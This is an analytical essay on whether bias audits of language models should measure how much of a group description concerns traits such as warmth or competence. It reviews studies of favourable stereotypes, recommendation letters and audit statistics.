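None of these studies of corrections measures the prevalence of Warmth or Competence in a model's descriptions of groups before and after the correction. GPT-3.5 Turbo had already been through post-training when its word lists showed the differences, so post-training doesn't remove them entirely. It may affect direction more than prevalence. In the taxonomy study by Nicolas and Caliskan, ChatGPT's words about Morality had an average direction of 0.30, compared with −0.09 for people and −0.14 for the base version of Llama 3, yet both models matched people equally well on prevalence. As with the gap in valence, other differences between the two models could be responsible.

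## Whether audits should report prevalence

The argument for reporting prevalence has four premises:

1. Prevalence is distinct from direction and valence.
2. Unequal prevalence can harm a group even when every trait is favourable.
3. Existing audits and corrections do not reliably catch it.
4. Auditors can measure it well enough to act on.

There is good evidence that prevalence is distinct from direction, though it comes from old models. In GPT-3.5's descriptions of social categories, direction predicted prevalence poorly.

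The claim about existing audits is also well supported, because even tests that compare subject matter detect only the differences their designers thought to look for. The effect of corrections on prevalence is unknown.

The claims about harm and measurement are more open to dispute.

### Harm to the person described

Psychologists commonly define prejudice as a negative evaluation of a person or group, which excludes favourable stereotypes. Siy and Cheryan (2016) note that people voice negative stereotypes less than they did a few decades ago, but that this change has largely not extended to favourable ones, which can still pass as praise.

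People don't always take favourable stereotypes about their group as praise. In an experiment that Siy and Cheryan published in 2013, a White partner, who was secretly working for the researchers, gave Asian American participants a maths task and kept a language task. The partner told some participants that they were getting the maths task because "all Asians are good at math". These participants reported more anger and annoyance than those who got the task without comment, apparently because they felt that the partner saw them only as members of their race.

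Favourable stereotypes may also affect performance. In *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, Cheryan and Bodenhausen gave a 20-question maths test to 49 Asian American women students who said maths was very important to them. Before the test, each woman answered questions about her race, her gender or herself as an individual. The women asked about race got 71% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 83% for those asked about themselves and 81% for those asked about gender. They also reported more trouble concentrating than the women asked about themselves.

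None of the preliminary questions mentioned maths. But those about race asked how other people view the group, and Cheryan and Bodenhausen think this made the women worry about living up to a reputation. The main comparison had only 16 women on each side, and the published statistics imply a 95% range of about 3 to 21 percentage points for the drop.

An earlier experiment by Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady found the opposite. They reminded Asian American women of their ethnicity more subtly, by asking whether they spoke more than one language, and the women did better at maths. Cheryan and Bodenhausen suggest that a favourable stereotype helps when it gives people private confidence and hurts when they feel others expect them to do well. That would explain both results, but Cheryan and Bodenhausen didn't compare the two kinds of reminder in a single experiment.

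Research on stress is mixed too. *Model minority stereotype, school and socioeconomic achievement, and mental health* describes two studies by Yoo and colleagues on the belief that Asian Americans are unusually successful. Among adolescents, believing that Asian Americans succeed through hard work was associated with more stress about academic expectations, while believing that they face fewer barriers than other minorities was associated with less stress. Among college students, both beliefs were associated with worse outcomes. These correlations can't show that the stereotype caused the stress.

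All of this research concerns the content of a favourable stereotype, not how much of a description it takes up. A model that nearly always mentioned Asian people's competence would expose them to such remarks more often, but these studies didn't test whether the harm grows with the number of remarks.

### Harm to readers' beliefs

A favourable stereotype can also change what other people believe about a group. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, wrote fake newspaper articles about scientific research. One reported that Black people were better athletes than White people, and another that they were less intelligent. When asked, 44% of students who read the athletics article said it was biased, compared with 74% of those who read the intelligence article.

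In a later study, 154 students read one of these articles or a neutral one about the seabed. They then rated, from 1 to 9, how much nature explains any differences between Black and White people. The average rating was 6.04 after the article on athletics, 5.05 after the neutral article and 4.88 after the article on intelligence. A repeat with another 98 students gave the same pattern.

The favourable article also increased belief in an unfavourable stereotype. In a study of 107 American adults, participants rated how likely various people were to cheat or to be involved in a crime. Those who had read the article about athletics gave people with stereotypically Black names an average of 5.27 out of 9, compared with 4.43 among those who had read the neutral article. An article that described Black people as violent had almost no effect, with an average of 4.49.

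These results are striking, but the samples were fairly small and the results cover only one stereotype. Kay and colleagues also point out that the articles they used cited leading scientific journals and may have implied a biological difference. Calling nurses caring, as a chatbot might, does not imply a biological difference.

In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing frequency. They asked ChatGPT for favourable stereotypes and chose 40, such as "Women are nurturing". In the first experiment, 60 Americans saw a random half of the statements for two seconds each, then rated how true each of the 40 was. The second experiment, with 180 people, used a longer scale and asked half of them how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to a new member of the group.

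| Rating | Seen before | Not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Truth, from 1 to 6 | 4.14 | 3.93 |
| Truth, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Wrongness of using the stereotype, from 0 to 100 | 42.1 | 44.2 |

Seeing a favourable stereotype one more time made it seem truer and less wrong to use. The effects were small, but people had presumably come across most of these stereotypes many times already.

High prevalence usually means repeating a topic in different words, but Mattavelli and colleagues repeated whole sentences. It is an open question whether reading "kind", "gentle" and "caring" has the same effect as reading "caring" three times.

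### Effects on decisions

Reference letters are the most useful evidence on decisions, because employers act on them and nearly all of them are favourable. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, by Madera, Hebl and Martin, measured the share of communal words (such as "kind") and agentic words (such as "ambitious") in each of 624 letters for 194 applicants to psychology posts at an American university. Letters for women had more communal words and fewer agentic adjectives, even after the researchers controlled for publications, honours and teaching experience.

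Madera and colleagues then removed names and gender from the letters and asked six psychology professors to rate how hireable each applicant seemed. Letters with more communal language got lower ratings (a standardised coefficient of −0.28), while agentic language made no significant difference. The applicant's gender also made no significant difference, even though women's letters contained more communal language.

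The study can't show that the communal words caused the lower ratings. Someone who has little to say about an applicant's research may write about the applicant's kindness instead, and the professors may have given lower ratings because of the lack of research. The measure also counted mentions of other people, such as colleagues and family. Communal adjectives made up only 0.69% of the words, or about four words in a 600-word letter, so a word or two could change a letter's score a lot.

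Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, ran experiments that avoid the problem of identifying cause. They first analysed nearly 9,000 recommendation letters for economists seeking their first academic jobs. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that stressed ability, and 2 to 3 points more likely to get one that stressed hard work.

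The researchers then wrote three versions of a letter that differed in only three sentences. Those sentences praised the candidate's ability ("bright and creative") in one version, praised their hard work ("extremely hardworking") in another and were neutral in the third. In one experiment, 514 academic economists chose the version that would most persuade them to interview the candidate. In another, members of the public with degrees chose whom to hire for a quiz and earned more if their choice did well. Across both experiments, about 55% to 61% chose the ability letter, 21% to 32% the hard-work letter and 11% to 18% the neutral one.

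This is good evidence that the subject of praise can affect a decision, but recruiters saw the versions side by side, which makes differences easy to notice. When the economists rated each version separately, from 0 to 10, the median was 9 for all three. They may also have read "bright" as higher praise than "hardworking", in which case the versions differed in strength as well as subject.

Women benefited more than men from an ability letter, and recruiters tended to favour women over men with the same letter. This advantage shrank once Hochleitner and colleagues took into account which letters women got. It became a disadvantage of about 5% only where the people choosing the letters had stereotyped or uninformed views about gender.

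In the stereotype dictionaries, ability and hard work both belong to Competence, so an auditor who reported only Warmth and Competence would miss the difference between the two letters. To detect it, the auditor would have to report Ability and Assertiveness separately.

Favourable stereotypes can also affect advice. The psychologist Alexander Czopp asked White participants to advise a school student who was good at sport but struggling in class. All participants saw the same profile, with a photograph of either a Black or a White student. Men who strongly endorsed favourable stereotypes of Black people told the Black student to put sport ahead of schoolwork and gave the White student the opposite advice. Women did not do this, and general dislike of Black people did not predict the advice.

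A favourable stereotype may help the group it describes and harm another. *Presumed Competent* cites research in which teachers rated Asian students more highly than White students with similar test scores. Having a single Asian student in the class also made teachers rate Black and Hispanic students more negatively relative to White students who did equally well. An auditor who finds that a model emphasises one group's competence should check which groups get less of that emphasis.

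Nobody appears to have tested whether prevalence in text written by a language model changes what readers think or do. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by having a model write equally favourable letters in which either 30% or 45% of the sentences concern competence, assigning them to recruiters at random, and comparing how many candidates get interviews. For now, the claim that unequal prevalence causes harm is plausible, with the best support coming from hiring.

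Some researchers would count a narrow portrayal of a group as harmful whatever its effect on readers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats flattening a group as a way of reducing it to an essence, and as especially harmful to groups that people have historically portrayed as one-dimensional. On this view, a model that wrote about little except one group's warmth would do harm even if every recruiter ignored it. But the view needs some limit, or it would also apply to a model that wrote mainly about the competence of engineers.

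### How accurately auditors can measure prevalence

Prevalence scores are about as valid as the direction scores that researchers already use, since GPT-3.5's prevalence scores matched people's at least as closely as its direction scores did. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because an error in the dictionaries, such as overcounting Morality, matters less when it affects both groups equally.

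An audit needs several word lists per group to measure prevalence precisely. Suppose the true share of Competence words is 31% for one group and 43% for another. With one 50-word list per group, the standard error of the gap is about 10 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss the gap or find one twice as large. With ten independent lists per group, the standard error falls to about 3 points. These figures are approximate because words within a list are related. Running the same prompt ten times doesn't help if the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the auditor should vary the names or terms used for each group.

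Auditors can therefore establish that two groups differ. Deciding whether a developer should act on the difference is harder, because that requires some idea of what the shares ought to be.

### What counts as neutral

There are at least four candidates for a neutral level, and each gives a bad answer in some cases.

| Neutral level | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all groups | Letters for applicants with identical CVs | A model would have to mention health as often for engineers as for people with diabetes |
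| The shares in people's descriptions | Checking whether a model has added stereotypes that people don't hold | A model would pass if it wrote more about Warmth for Black people and more about Competence for Asian people, as Americans do |
| Real frequencies | Facts about fictional characters, such as their jobs | A model would pass if it made most secretaries women because most real ones are |
| Relevance to the task | Letters and other texts with a clear purpose | An auditor who thinks nursing is mostly about kindness would pass a letter that left out a nurse's clinical skill |

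Real frequencies have a further problem, which is that they usually don't determine what share of a description a subject should take up.

Matching what people believe about a group can also be very different from matching what is true of it. Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, showed people abstract art and inkblots and asked for the objects, concepts and feelings that came to mind. Other participants predicted what members of various groups would write, and so did two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B. The researchers then had each model guess, from the words alone, which of two groups an answer belonged to. The table shows how often the models guessed correctly for Republicans and Democrats; chance is 50%.

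| Answers | GPT-4o mini guessing | Llama guessing |
|---|---|---|
| What Republicans and Democrats wrote themselves | 49% | 46% |
| What people predicted they would write | 65% | 57% |
| What GPT-4o mini predicted they would write | 90% | 84% |

Republicans and Democrats saw much the same things in the pictures. People expected a moderate difference, and GPT-4o mini predicted a huge one. A model that matched people's predictions perfectly would still exaggerate the difference, which was very small. Further training on real participants' answers did not solve the problem.

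No single reference level works for every audit, so auditors should choose one for each task and explain the choice. Equal shares are easiest to defend when two prompts differ only in a name, because nothing else in the prompts could justify a difference. Human data are also useful for comparison, and Nicolas and Caliskan recommend them as a benchmark for the biases one would expect to find, but an expected bias isn't necessarily acceptable.

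Established measures have this problem too. *Redirected, Not Removed* treats a stereotype score of 0.5 as unbiased. In one of its tests, a model chooses which of four Indian castes or communities completes the sentence "The ____ person was considered pure and sacred". If only "Brahmin" counts as the stereotypical answer, a model that chose at random would score 0.25 and appear to avoid the stereotype.

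### Accuracy and definitions

A gap between occupations is not necessarily bias. A defender of the model could reasonably argue that engineers are skilled, so a description of them should mention skill. Describing rich people as "wealthy" is not bias either, because the word merely defines the category.

Accuracy doesn't explain all of the gaps, though. Musicians are skilled too, yet GPT-3.5 wrote less about their competence than about engineers' competence. A description can be entirely true and still mislead by what it leaves out, as when a letter praises a scientist's kindness but never mentions her research.

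The objection is weakest for names. A Hispanic surname doesn't imply anything about a person's competence, so it can't justify writing less about that person's competence. This is another reason to test names as well as categories.

### Knowing a stereotype and using it

Asking a model what most Americans think tests whether it can report a stereotype, not whether it applies one. Results from Zhao and colleagues show how much the two can differ. When they told GPT-4o mini that it was a Republican or a Democrat and showed it the pictures, its answers for the two parties were almost impossible to tell apart (51%). The gap appeared only when they asked it to predict what each party's supporters would write. They studied what groups see in pictures, not what the groups are like, so their results are only indirect evidence about word lists.

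A blunter prompt led to the same conclusions, and models' word lists predicted the content of their stories. But prevalence varied between some of the prompts in the 2025 study by Nicolas and Caliskan, so an auditor can't assume that a gap found with one prompt will be the same size with another.

This objection applies to relying on word lists, not to measuring prevalence. Lists are an easy way to find gaps worth investigating. To learn whether a gap affects users, the auditor should measure prevalence in the letters, stories or advice that people ask for.

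### Whether valence is enough

Valence is simpler, and an auditor with time for only one measure should probably choose it. It catches insults and accusations of crime, which are the most obviously harmful content. But once the auditor has collected the descriptions, measuring prevalence takes little more than another dictionary lookup.

Developers also seem to have done more about unfavourable stereotypes than favourable ones. *Redirected, Not Removed* tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on sentences with the group left blank. The models refused to answer 13.6% of the unfavourable sentences about race but only 3.4% of the favourable ones. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group, whether the sentence was favourable or not. If models keep getting better at avoiding unfavourable stereotypes,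 more of the remaining bias will be in favourable ones, where measuring valence is least useful.

### False alarms

Testing more measures produces more chance findings. An auditor who compared two groups on the prevalence of 14 dimensions, the direction of eight and overall valence would run 23 tests. If the groups didn't differ and the tests were independent, there would be a 69% chance of at least one result being significant at the usual 5% level.

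A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.002. GPT-3.5's gap in Warmth between Christians and Hindus (p = .001) would still be significant, but its gap in Competence between engineers and musicians (p = .006) would not. The correction is strict, so it would also miss some real differences. A better approach is to choose a few comparisons in advance, treat everything else as exploratory, and repeat any surprising result with new names and prompts.

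### A report on one pair of groups

The evidence supports reporting prevalence alongside direction and valence, but not yet a pass mark for it. For Hispanic and White surnames in GPT-3.5, the core of such a report would look like this:

| Measure | Hispanic surnames | White surnames | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average valence of all words | to be added | to be added | to be added |
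| Warmth direction | 0.83 | 0.95 | No |
| Competence direction | 0.93 | 0.88 | No |
| Warmth prevalence | 36% | 41% | No |
| Competence prevalence | 31% | 43% | Yes |

Nicolas and Caliskan's surname results cover direction and prevalence, so an auditor would have to add valence. The gap in Competence prevalence is six words in a list of 50 and is large by the usual convention (a Cohen's d of at least 0.99).

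The report should also give the exact prompt and model version, the number of surnames and lists, and a margin of error for each gap. It should separate Ability from Assertiveness and show which words replaced Competence words in the Hispanic lists, because words about foreignness would be more worrying than words about hobbies. The neutral result here would be equal shares across groups, because the prompts differ only in the surname.

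The auditor would then check whether the gap also appears in reference letters the model writes for applicants with identical CVs. If it did, the developer would have a specific fault to correct. If it didn't, the model could reproduce the stereotype on request but wouldn't be applying it to job applicants.
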